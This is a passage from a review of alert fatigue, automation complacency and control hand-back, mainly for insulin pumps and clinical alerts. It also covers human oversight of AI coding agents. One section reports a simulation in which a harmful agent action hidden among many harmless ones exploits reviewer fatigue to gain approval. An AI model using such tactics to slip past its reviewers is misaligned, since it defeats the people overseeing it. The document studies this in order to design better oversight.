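The extra activity may also have done harm. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest, new dialysis treatment and a gut infection that often follows antibiotics were more common with alerts, but fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure.

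Staff may have responded because these alerts were rare, about one for every three admissions. Each came with a task for a particular nurse and physician. But the trial didn't compare rare alerts with frequent ones, and an average over the whole study doesn't show whether staff responded less as the months passed.

Other trials have mixed results. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven earlier randomised studies with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16 percent lower with alerts, a reduction similar to SCREEN's, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Patients received antibiotics only about five minutes sooner.

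An alert may work better if it reaches someone who can act on it. In a trial of 598 emergency patients described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the software also notified a pharmacist, and the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours.

### When asking more often is less safe

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a human reviewer with limited attention. A coding agent proposed 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and a software guard decided which ones to send to the reviewer. Beyond the reviewer's capacity, sending more actions for review let more dangerous ones through. With a reviewer who could judge 25 actions before tiring, 42 percent of dangerous actions got through when the guard sent 64 percent of all actions for review, and 57 percent when it sent everything.

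An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88 percent of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the harmful one a 40 percent chance of approval. When it sent 26 percent, the chance was zero. These results depend on how quickly Turan assumed the reviewer would tire. No one has yet measured how quickly people tire when approving an agent's actions.

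The same trade-off applies to wearable alerts. Suppose a strict threshold detects 80 of every 100 dangerous lows, and the wearer responds to 90 percent of the alerts, so 72 lows get treated. A looser threshold detects 95 but sends many more alerts. If the response rate falls to 70 percent, only about 67 lows get treated. The looser threshold is better only if the wearer responds to at least 76 percent of alerts.

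Each unnecessary alert takes a few seconds to dismiss and can also lower r, the response rate in the decision formula, for later alerts. A system designed to account only for the dismissal time will send too many alerts.

### Evidence for the remedies

Removing useless alerts is the most obvious remedy for alert fatigue. Alruwaili and colleagues cite a study of British primary care in which clinicians who received more alerts also overrode a larger share of them. Fatigue could explain this, but clinicians with complicated patients may also receive more alerts that don't apply.

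Newton and colleagues report that redesigns have reduced the number of alerts and raised the share that clinicians accept, but that researchers have yet to show whether clinicians feel less fatigued. A higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that they do, because the rate can rise even if clinicians read alerts no more carefully. If clinicians accept 50 of 1,000 alerts and a hospital removes 500 that nobody accepts, the rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent.

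Hospitals can still remove many false alerts without losing useful ones. At the teaching hospital with 38,409 alerts, half were for one combination of two types of blood thinner. According to the evaluation, many alerts were false because the software searched too long a period for overlapping prescriptions and ignored facts about the patient, such as heart tracings. Correcting those rules would probably remove thousands of alerts while keeping the warning for patients who are taking both drugs.

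Removing duplicates is a good first step in reducing alerts from glucose devices. The phone and watch should repeat a pump alert only if the wearer doesn't respond to it, since the pump may be out of earshot. This wouldn't hide any event from the wearer, so it carries less risk than most other ways of reducing alerts.

Another approach is to sort alerts into tiers, so that only the most urgent ones interrupt and the rest wait in a list. Some of the junior doctors in Newton's study said that having to give a reason for overriding an important alert made them at least skim it. They also judged an alert's importance by how easy it was to dismiss. Colour and typeface helped less, and one doctor stopped noticing any format after seeing it 20 times in a day. These interviews suggest that the top tier has to stay small, but they did not compare hospitals with and without tiers.

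Personal thresholds have more support in diabetes. Giza and colleagues report that a low-glucose alert at 75 mg/dL worked best for keeping time below range under 1 percent, and a high-glucose alert at 170 mg/dL worked best for keeping time above range under 5 percent. They suggest that new users start with wide thresholds and tighten them as control improves. However, the tighter thresholds may not have caused the better control, since people with steady glucose can set tight thresholds without getting many more alerts.

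The right threshold also depends on how quickly the person has to act. When glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, moving a low alert from 70 to 75 gives five more minutes of warning, which may be worth a few false alerts to someone who can't feel lows. High-glucose alerts can usually wait. In some studies, delaying them reduced lows, because people were less likely to take insulin they didn't need.

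Waiting briefly for confirmation can also reduce the extra alerts caused by a tighter threshold. An analysis of data from 493 children estimated that alerts based on a glucose range of 70 to 140 mg/dL would sound 22 to 41 percent more often than alerts based on the usual range. Requiring three consecutive readings reduced that increase. With readings every five minutes, this requirement delays an alert by ten minutes, which does little harm when glucose is high but is too long when it is falling fast.

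Learned suppression, in which software stops sending the kinds of alert a person tends to dismiss, has the weakest evidence. Alruwaili and colleagues cite the closest support, a study of American hospitals in which tailoring kidney-related drug alerts to the patient led to fewer inappropriate overrides. Those alerts took account of the patient's condition but did not learn from the doctor's habits.

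Learning from dismissals can go wrong because the software can't tell why someone dismissed an alert. If a parent has stopped responding to night alarms out of exhaustion, the software may classify them as unnecessary. It could also remove alerts that people value but rarely act on. One of Newton's junior doctors was always grateful for alerts about discharge medicines, because a mistake with them could be disastrous.

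A designer can look for such mistakes by testing suppression the way SCREEN ran its alerts on silent wards. For a few months, the software would send every alert and record which ones it would have suppressed. Clinicians or wearers could then count how many of those were real emergencies before the software suppressed any.

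## Automation complacency

Alert fatigue weakens a person's response to the alerts they receive. A person can also stop checking for problems that don't trigger an alert. After a year without trouble, a pump wearer who used to check the device every few hours may check it once a day, and discover at bedtime that the tube came loose at lunch.

Automation complacency means checking a system less than its actual reliability warrants. Checking less often can be reasonable, since people adopt automation partly so that they can stop watching, and a reliable system needs less watching. To tell whether a wearer is complacent, one has to know how often the system fails, how much harm an unnoticed failure does, and how much effort a check takes.

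### How often to check

Suppose a check costs c in attention, the system fails q times a day, and an unnoticed failure does h of harm every hour. A person who checks every T hours will take T/2 hours on average to notice a failure. The checks and the unnoticed failures together cost, per day,

24c/T + qhT/2

This is lowest when

T = √(48c / qh)

Suppose c is 1 and h is 20, which are invented values. If the pump fails once every 20 days, the wearer should check it about every 7 hours. If a better pump fails once every 80 days, the best interval is about 14 hours, so failures that are four times as rare justify only half as many checks. Checking the better pump every 14 hours is therefore sensible, although the same interval would be complacent with the first pump.

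Real wearers should probably check more often than this, because a blocked tube does more harm per hour once ketoacidosis begins. The pump's own alerts are a reason to check less often, since they catch some failures. Under the formula, one missed failure is weak evidence of complacency, because even someone who checks at the right interval will find some failures late. A complacent person may also go years without missing one.

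### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why people monitor automation badly. Writing about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, she argued that designers automate because they consider human operators unreliable. They then leave those same operators to watch the machine and do the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

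Vigilance experiments have found that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they are.

The operator also has no good standard for judging the machine. Its owners installed it because it decides better or faster than a person, so a person can't check each decision as it happens. Someone wearing an insulin pump can't tell whether 0.4 units an hour was the right rate at 3:15 p.m., but can notice that their glucose has been high since lunch.

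Automation can also hide its own faults. Suppose a fifth of the insulin leaks out where the tube meets the skin. Glucose starts to rise, the algorithm increases the dose, and the readings return to normal. The pump now has to deliver 42.5 units a day for the example wearer to receive the usual 34. If the leak grows until the algorithm reaches its dose limits, glucose climbs quickly and the wearer has had no warning. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor for unusual corrections and that they fail obviously. A message that insulin use was a quarter above normal would reveal the leak while it was still small.

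Operators lose skills when a machine does the work. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Bainbridge warned that after months of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

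She also raised the concern that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by hand, which later operators would never acquire. The same could happen in diabetes. An adult who counted carbohydrates for 20 years before getting an automated pump has a lot of experience to fall back on, but a child who starts on one soon after diagnosis may not.

### Experiments on complacency

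Bainbridge's paper argued from plant experience and earlier research. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the software missed.

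For some participants, the software caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, throughout the experiment. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant software were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than those whose software kept changing.

Some people in the constant group had software that was consistently poor. If they had matched their attention to its error rate, they would have watched it closely, so the result is difficult to explain as justified reliance. It suggests that people relax when a system behaves predictably, even if it performs poorly.

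When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people detected them very well, whatever the software's reliability. People who missed failures while doing other tasks were able to see them but were attending to something else. This is discouraging for home devices, because a pump wearer is nearly always doing something else.

A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. The review also concluded that automation bias, which means following a system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, affects both individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. On this evidence, a leaflet that tells wearers to stay alert will do little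 to prevent either problem.

Varying the software's reliability kept people attentive in the 1993 experiment. Bainbridge had already advised against adding deliberate failures for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting the system.

### False alerts and missed events

A monitoring system can send a false alert or miss a real event, and people adapt differently to each. In theory, false alerts should make people respond less to alerts, and missed events should make them check more while the system is silent.

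Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of the 80 trials that counted. One group had no help, and a second had a spoken alert that was always right. A third group received 32 false alerts, and a fourth had an alert that missed 32 of the 40 times the gauge left its range.

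Students whose software missed some failures adapted almost ideally. They responded to every alert, since the alerts were always right, and caught about 95 percent of the failures the software missed.

Students who received false alerts were worse at telling real failures from normal readings than any other group, including those with no help. They accepted 93 percent of the correct alerts but also 35 percent of the false ones. Their steering also suffered while the software was silent, which means they were checking the gauge then too. The false alerts had made them trust the software less, both when it alerted them and when it was silent. The extra checking was unnecessary because this software never missed a failure.

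These students knew in advance which kind of error to expect, and the errors were far more common than on any device people would buy. Nobody has a chance to become complacent about software that misses four failures out of five, so the danger comes with better software. Suppose a device catches 80 percent of failures and its user, who has learned to keep checking, catches 95 percent of the rest. Together they catch 99 percent. If a better device catches 98 percent and its user, who has almost stopped checking, catches a fifth of the rest, together they catch 98.4 percent. The second user misses slightly more failures but can give nearly all of their attention to other things, and many people would reasonably prefer that.

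### Wrong advice

The 2010 review distinguishes two errors that automation bias can produce. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. In a commission error, a person does the wrong thing because the system suggested it.

Radiologists have supplied some of the clearest measurements of commission errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they understood to be an AI system, and some of the suggestions were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly:

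| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures compare different cases, not the same cases with and without advice. Correct suggestions may also have raised the accuracy in the first column, so the table doesn't show how accurate the radiologists would have been alone.

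Language models give advice in fluent prose, and doctors can question it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence so far. In one trial, physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled when a language model gave them wrong advice, which fits the 2010 review's pessimism about training. But all the physicians had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

Another recent experiment suggests that knowledge of the subject protects people better. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave cases with AI risk estimates to trainee radiologists at two levels of seniority. The more senior trainees' odds of automation bias were about a tenth of the juniors' (odds ratio 0.09). The study had only about 20 trainees, who read descriptions instead of images, so the true difference could be much smaller.

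People can also rely on a system too little. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians would have done better on those cases by accepting its answers more often.

Relying on AI can also help in routine use. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support for reading mammograms raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women both with and without AI. The radiologists in this trial may have been as inclined to follow the software as those in the 2023 experiment, but the software was usually right, and automation bias does harm in proportion to how often the advice is wrong.

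### Skill after regular use of AI

A 2025 study of colonoscopy offers a modern test of Bainbridge's warning about fading skills. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can highlight possible adenomas on the screen. The study compared examinations that doctors did without the software, before and after it came into routine use. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

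Sánchez classes this as a signal that needs further testing, because it is a single before-and-after study. Without a comparison group, other changes over the same period could explain the fall. After the software arrived, the patients examined without it may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Detection rates also vary with the setting by much more than the six-point fall. In two randomised trials of such software, doctors working without it found adenomas in 40.4 percent of patients in one and 20.3 percent in the other.

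If the loss is real, it matters only when the software is absent. In the same two trials, the software raised detection by 14.4 and 8.8 percentage points. A doctor who gains that much with the software and loses 6 points without it detects more overall if the software runs in at least 30 to 40 percent of examinations. This calculation combines results from different hospitals, and none of these studies measured how many patients later developed cancer. Still, it suggests the risk is greatest for doctors who train with the software and then move to a clinic without it.

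### Missed boluses on hybrid systems

An insulin pump may weaken habits as well as skills. In *I Think I Could Have Used It Better*, Roberts, Dart and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Australians aged 13 to 22 after six months on a Medtronic hybrid closed loop. All had high glucose levels at the start. Their average HbA1c fell from 10.2 to 9.1 percent, a real improvement but still well above the recommended 7 percent.

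All ten users came to trust the system, most within weeks. One described "constantly checking on it" at first, then simply trusting it. Several also did less than the system needed them to do. One took boluses only for big meals, and another grew tired of taking them and began to forget. A third admitted relying on the pump to fix high readings even though it "didn't really work."

That last participant wasn't strictly complacent, because they knew that the pump wasn't making up for the missed doses. Others said they could not be bothered or wanted to put diabetes aside for a while. Their average score on a questionnaire about diabetes distress rose slightly, from 35 to 42, where more than 40 counts as high. They were mostly worn out. Reminders to check the pump would not help with that, but a system that needs no meal announcements might.

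One participant's account comes closer to complacency. This person had stopped thinking about the fat in meals because "the automation will eventually get it down." Their HbA1c fell from about 11 percent to 8.6, then rose to 9, which they partly blamed on missed boluses. They seem to have overestimated what the pump could do.

Coutant, Bismuth and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses*, measured how much a missed bolus costs. They studied 60 French children, aged 6 to 12 when they enrolled, who began with a pump and glucose sensor that did not adjust insulin automatically. The children then used Control-IQ in the evening and at night for 18 weeks, and around the clock for another 54. The share of days with at least one missed bolus rose from 12 percent on the ordinary pump to 22 percent at the end. Average time in range depended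 on both the pump and the number of boluses missed that day:

| Boluses missed that day | Ordinary pump and sensor | Control-IQ around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 67% |
| One | 50% | 65% |
| Two or more | 45% | 62% |

Missing two or more boluses in a day reduced the children's time in range by 9 percentage points on the ordinary pump and by 5 points, or about 72 minutes, on Control-IQ. Even when they missed two or more boluses on Control-IQ, the children spent almost two hours longer in range than on days with no missed boluses on the ordinary pump.

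Automation may not have caused the extra missed boluses. Every child went through the phases in the same order and was more than a year older by the end, and parents begin to hand over some of the work at that age. The study also counted a bolus as missed only if glucose rose steeply afterwards, so it left out missed boluses that the algorithm covered well and may overstate the harm from the average one.

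### Complacency or sensible delegation

Whether the children's families were complacent depends on what they knew and what they gained by skipping boluses. If a family knows that skipping two boluses reduces time in range by about 72 minutes and accepts this for a day without arguments about snacks, they have knowingly delegated a task to the pump. The records partly fit this explanation, since 42 percent of the missed boluses were for the afternoon snack, often the smallest meal of the day. If the family instead believes that the pump covers snacks completely, they trust it to do more than it can.

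The children also almost stopped taking extra insulin to correct high readings, from about 0.09 units per kilogram of body weight a day on the ordinary pump to 0.01. This was sensible delegation, because the pump now gives corrections itself and a second dose could cause low blood sugar.

Delegating a task to an insulin pump can be safe while the pump works but harmful when it fails. On a hybrid system, a steep glucose rise with no recorded meal can indicate a blocked tube, but it is weaker evidence if the wearer often misses boluses. Suppose that over 100 days, blocked tubes cause two steep rises, and illness or a badly estimated meal causes two more. If the wearer never misses a bolus, half of the steep rises mean a blocked tube, so each one is worth investigating. If the wearer misses a bolus on 22 of those days, and each miss causes a steep rise, there are 26 in total and only about 8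 percent mean a blocked tube. That wearer will probably assume that the latest rise comes from another snack they forgot to bolus for and wait for the pump to correct it.

Coutant and colleagues found no ketoacidosis among 60 children who used Control-IQ for 72 weeks. This is reassuring, but it amounts to only about 83 years of use, so the true rate could be as high as 3 or 4 cases a year for every 100 children. Coutant and colleagues warn that families have to keep up their safety skills as such systems become more common.

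Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A pump wearer might do the equivalent by counting carbohydrates and choosing every dose one day a month. Based on the figures for the French children, time in range would fall by about 13 points that day, or less than half a point averaged over the month. It is unknown how much practice wearers need to keep the skill, and those already worn out by diabetes may refuse to do it.

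### People who supervise AI agents

Software agents now put many people in the position of Bainbridge's operators. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions.

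Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Their confidence was about as high when they had fixed the defect, so it did not help identify mistakes. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

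Skill in the subject helped people catch errors more than familiarity with the tool did, as seems to have been the case for the radiologists. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

Visible failures made participants more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task with an obvious fault, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group is very small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. One regular AI user described the habit in an interview before the experiment: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

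This experiment is stronger evidence of complacency than a missed bolus. Four of the six outputs were faulty, so closer checking was worthwhile, and most participants thought they had checked enough. But they were working in a laboratory on code that nobody would use, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer has with a live product or a wearer has with insulin.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents. The overseer of an agent has to follow its plans, judge each step and approve its actions, often while trying to get something else done. Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use of agents weakens the abilities that overseeing them requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers can train future models on people's approvals, so if people approve without looking, the models may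 learn that poor work is acceptable. Their position paper draws on other people's experiments and doesn't measure how quickly the abilities fade.

Recommended safeguards include having developers build in deliberate pauses at important points, and having organisations train overseers to recognise fatigue, rotate them, and give them work that maintains their skills. A company can rotate the people who approve an agent's code, and two parents can take turns overseeing a child's insulin pump, but a person who manages their own pump has no one to take over.

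The remedy that transfers most easily is Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. Participants in the coding experiment readily dealt with faults that made a check fail. A home agent might report "I could not confirm that the door locked" instead of listing the door among its finished tasks. A pump might point out a meal-sized rise in glucose with no recorded bolus and ask whether the wearer has eaten. If not, the wearer should check the tube.

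### Measuring complacency at home

Most of the evidence on complacency comes from laboratories and workplaces, and studies that measure it in people using devices at home appear to be scarce. In the two insulin studies, Roberts and colleagues asked people what they remembered doing and Coutant and colleagues counted missed boluses, but neither study recorded how often anyone checked that the pump was working.

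A direct study would measure how often each wearer looks at the pump, how often it fails, and how long each failure goes unnoticed. Pumps could log how often wearers look at them automatically. If tubes failed as often as in the earlier example, 100 wearers would have about 450 failures in three months, so researchers would not have to stage any. Researchers could compare new users with people in their third year. If pumps failed just as often in the third year, but wearers looked at them half as often and found blocked tubes hours later than new users did, they would either have checked too much as beginners or have become complacent since. The time each group took to find a fault, and what happened to their glucose in the meantime, would help to show which.

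## Passing control between the system and the person

The plant operators Bainbridge described had to take over when a plant went beyond what its automation could handle. People who wear or live with automatic devices have to do the same, usually without training or a colleague to call. In a hand-back, the system stops acting automatically and returns the task to the person. In an override, the person stops, changes or replaces what the system is doing.

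### Pumps that leave automatic mode

Medtronic's 670G insulin pump returned to manual mode if it lost the sensor signal, the sensor expired, it detected a problem with insulin delivery, or glucose stayed too high or too low for too long. In manual mode, the pump delivered the preset basal rate, and the wearer had to make any other change.

There were sensible reasons for these rules. If glucose stays above 250 mg/dL for three hours while the algorithm keeps adding insulin, the sensor may be wrong, which would make more insulin dangerous, or the tube may be blocked, which would make it useless. The wearer can find out which it is with a fingerstick. But the rule also turns off the algorithm when glucose is hardest to control, and the preset rate may be lower than the rate the algorithm had reached.

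*Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* (Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues, 2019) followed 105 children who used the system at home for three months. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) tested the newer algorithm, which Medtronic sells in the 780G, on teenagers and adults for about three months.

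| | 670G | 780G |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 105, aged 7–13 | 157, aged 14–75 |
| Exits from automatic mode, per person per week | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Time in automatic mode | 81% (median) | 95% (mean) |
| Common reasons for exits | Prolonged high glucose, failed sensor check, missed calibration | Wearer turned it off, missed calibration, expired sensor |
| Time in range before and during the trial | 56%, then 65% | 69%, then 75% |

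At these rates, a child on the 670G would have about 300 exits a year and a 780G user about 60. Part of the gap must come from differences between the participants. In the 780G trial, people aged 14 to 21 had 1.6 exits a week and older adults had 1.1, so younger children would probably have had more, but age is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. Better sensors can't explain it either, because both trials used the same model of glucose sensor and required wearers to calibrate it with fingersticks.

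Time in automatic mode can be compared more closely by age. In the 670G's earlier trial, the median was 76 percent for adolescents and 88 percent for adults. With the 780G, the averages were 94 percent for adolescents and 95 percent for adults, and the gap between the two groups almost disappeared.

Carlson and colleagues also list exits under "Safe Basal", a steady rate of insulin that the pump gives for a limited time when it lacks usable sensor data. The pump returns to manual mode only if that time runs out. A wearer who calibrates the sensor an hour late may therefore not have to restart the automatic mode.

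About a quarter of the 780G's exits happened between midnight and 6 a.m., so the pump handed back control about as often per hour while people slept as while they were awake. Each person had a night-time exit roughly once every three weeks. Both trials required another person nearby overnight, an adult for the children and a caregiver living in the same building for the older participants. Neither trial can show how safely a pump hands control to someone who is asleep and lives alone.

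### What frequent hand-back did to use

Outside trials, up to a third of people on a first-generation system stopped using its algorithm within three to six months, according to a review of the psychological research, *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (Nefs, 2022). In some samples, particularly younger ones, average use fell to half of the time by six months. Kadiyala and colleagues report that across studies of everyday use, the 670G was in automatic mode 63 to 90 percent of the time and later systems 90 to 99 percent.

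People who stopped using the 670G cited its frequent exits and calibration requests, according to Carlson and colleagues. Nefs also lists problems with insurance and supplies, discomfort from wearing the devices, and disappointment with the results. In one group of 32 adults at an urban hospital, 31 percent never turned the automatic mode on, so exits can't have been the reason. Black and Hispanic patients were overrepresented among these patients, although their insurance and education were similar to those of the others.

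People with a higher HbA1c at the start tended to use the algorithm less, even though they had more to gain from it. The exit rules may have contributed, because someone whose glucose is often above 250 will trigger the rule for prolonged highs more often than someone usually near the target, and so will have more work to do.

The FLAIR trial, described earlier, compared the two systems directly. On the newer system, time in range was four percentage points higher and HbA1c was slightly lower (7.4 percent against 7.6). Participants using it spent 86 percent of the time in automatic mode, less than in Carlson's trial. Nefs describes a randomised crossover trial of two generations of AID in which people found the burden of glucose monitoring easier to live with on the newer one, though their diabetes distress was about the same.

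FLAIR can't separate the effect of fewer exits from the effects of the newer system's other changes. But the trials, records of everyday use and the reasons people gave for stopping all suggest that frequently handing control back to the person reduced use of the 670G.

A designer has to count this loss when setting the exit rules. Suppose automatic dosing raises time in range by 10 points for everyone who uses it, and a third of people give it up. The average gain across everyone who started is then 6.7 points. A less cautious version that raised time in range by only 8 points but kept everyone would do more good overall, provided it didn't cause severe lows more often. Nefs suggests that clinics review exits and algorithm use in the first one to three months to find people who are struggling before they stop.

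### Pumps that stop and wait

When the 670G left automatic mode, it normally kept delivering insulin at the preset rate. Some faults are more serious because the pump then delivers no insulin until the wearer responds.

On November 25, 2026, the FDA announced that Tandem was recalling certain Mobi insulin pumps that could report a blocked tube when nothing was blocked. The pump then suspends insulin until the wearer acknowledges the alert and restarts delivery, according to Newsroom America, a news site that reported the notice. By October 28, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. Tandem told customers to stop using the identified pumps and sent new instructions to everyone else with a Mobi. Owners can check the serial number to see whether they need a replacement (Ticong, 2026, *Tandem Mobi Insulin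 Pump Recall*).

Stopping is a reasonable first response to a real blockage, because pushing more insulin into a blocked tube doesn't help the wearer, and insulin that collects behind the blockage may arrive all at once when the tube clears. But a pump that can't distinguish a real blockage from a false one also cuts off insulin to people whose tubes are clear. If the wearer from the earlier examples sleeps through a false alert for six hours, they miss 4.2 units of basal insulin, enough to leave glucose about 210 mg/dL higher.

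Alert fatigue adds to the danger, because a wearer who has had five false alerts may restart the pump after a real one without checking the tube.

Two recalls in 2025 involved problems with parts that alert the wearer and have no role in delivering insulin. The Mobi pump checks the electric current through its vibration motor. Some software versions wrongly detected a motor fault, triggered a "Malfunction 12" and stopped insulin delivery, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice for the Mobi. The pump also lost contact with the glucose sensor and the phone app, so the wearer lost both the insulin and the readings that would have shown it had stopped.

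Tandem's t:slim X2 pump runs a similar check on its speaker. Its software measures the speaker's current and triggers "Malfunction 16" if the value is outside a set range, according to a Tandem notice reposted by the equipment supplier AdaptHealth (2025). This time the fault was real, because some speakers had bad wiring. But according to a separate FDA notice, the pump again stopped delivering insulin and became unusable. Tandem Diabetes Care (2025) counted 700 confirmed adverse events, meaning high blood sugar or a need for medical care.

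In an earlier recall, a fault in a phone app meant for convenience could cut off the wearer's insulin. In 2024, version 2.7 of Tandem's iPhone app kept crashing and restarting. Each cycle added Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and insulin delivery stopped (Cardiovascular Business, *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries*). A first update didn't fully fix the problem, and Tandem released another on August 20, according to the FDA.

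| Recall | What led the pump to stop | Was the suspected part faulty? | Injuries reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app, 2024 | Battery drained by a crashing app | The app was | 224 |
| Speaker, 2025 | Abnormal current in the speaker | Yes | 59 |
| Vibration motor, 2025 | Abnormal current in the vibration motor | No | 4 |
| Blocked tube, 2026 | Apparent blockage | No | 1,248 |

These counts don't show which fault was most dangerous to an individual wearer, because the recalls covered different numbers of pumps for different lengths of time. Reports to a manufacturer also don't prove that the fault caused each injury. The reports do show that stopping insulin is not always a harmless response to doubt.

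### A safe default when nobody answers

Stopping a machine, such as a saw or a drone that can land, is often the safe choice. An insulin pump is different because the wearer needs insulin all the time, so stopping it is also an action, and the harm increases with each hour it stays stopped.

A pump with a failed speaker can't warn of a blocked tube or an empty reservoir, which a designer could take as a reason to stop it. If tubes block once every 20 days, as in the earlier example, continuing leaves a 5 percent chance on any one day of a blockage that the wearer may learn about late. Stopping, however, is certain to interrupt insulin, and the wearer may learn about that late too, because the speaker has failed.

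The pump could instead keep delivering insulin and alert the user through whatever channels still work. Tandem planned a similar approach, a software update with earlier detection of speaker failure and persistent vibration alerts. The FDA notice told owners to turn on notifications in the pump's phone app and use the glucose sensor's own app as a second source of alerts until the update arrived.

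A suspected blockage is harder, because continuing at the full rate could build up insulin behind a real one. The pump could make small attempts to restart, stopping each time the pressure still looked wrong. If the software allowed no more than 0.5 units in total before someone responded, at most 0.5 extra units would arrive together when a real blockage cleared, enough to lower the example wearer's glucose by 25 mg/dL. If the alert was false, insulin would start again within minutes, and the wearer would avoid most of the 210 mg/dL rise. These figures are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to test how much insulin a particular tube can hold back.

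| Suspected problem | Danger of continuing | Default while nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor readings | The dose may not suit current glucose | Return to the preset rate |
| Blocked tube | Insulin may build up and arrive at once | Small restart attempts up to a cap, with repeated alerts |
| Faulty speaker or vibration motor | The wearer may miss a later alert | Keep delivering and alert through the other channels |
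| Software giving too much insulin | Severe low glucose within hours | Turn off automatic dosing, keep the preset rate |
| Pump unable to control its own flow | Severe low glucose within hours | Stop |

Tandem used the fourth of these defaults in its 2025 recall of Control-IQ+ software that miscalculated doses. Only the default in the last row is a complete stop, because a pump that can't control its flow has no safe rate to fall back on.

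Whatever the system does by default, a person has to replace a blocked tube or a broken pump. If the wearer doesn't respond, the system can alert a relative, much as the home monitor in the emergency-call example called for help. That works only if the relative can see what has happened. In the comparison by Kadiyala and colleagues, followers of a Control-IQ user could see glucose readings but no pump data. A parent in another house might watch a child's glucose climb for hours without learning that the pump had stopped.

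### Why wearers override their pumps

In Carlson's trial of the 780G, wearers ended automatic mode on purpose about 0.3 times a week each, about as often as they lost it by missing a calibration. For *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults* (2026), Hjortdahl, Årsand and Joakimsen interviewed five Norwegians who used the 780G and were active every week. The five had well-controlled diabetes and a university education, and people with complaints may have been keener to take part, so the interviews show reasons for overriding the system but not how common it is.

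Exercise was the main reason wearers took over from the pump's automatic mode. The pump has a temporary target that reduces insulin, but wearers should set it one to two hours before exercise so that insulin already in the body can wear off. One participant pointed out that people visiting friends don't plan the bike ride home an hour ahead. Another had "given up on temporary targets" and wanted a lower target during exercise, to get more insulin. Several felt that automatic mode responded too slowly when exercise intensity changed, so they dosed by hand. Some took the pump off and later had high glucose from going without insulin.

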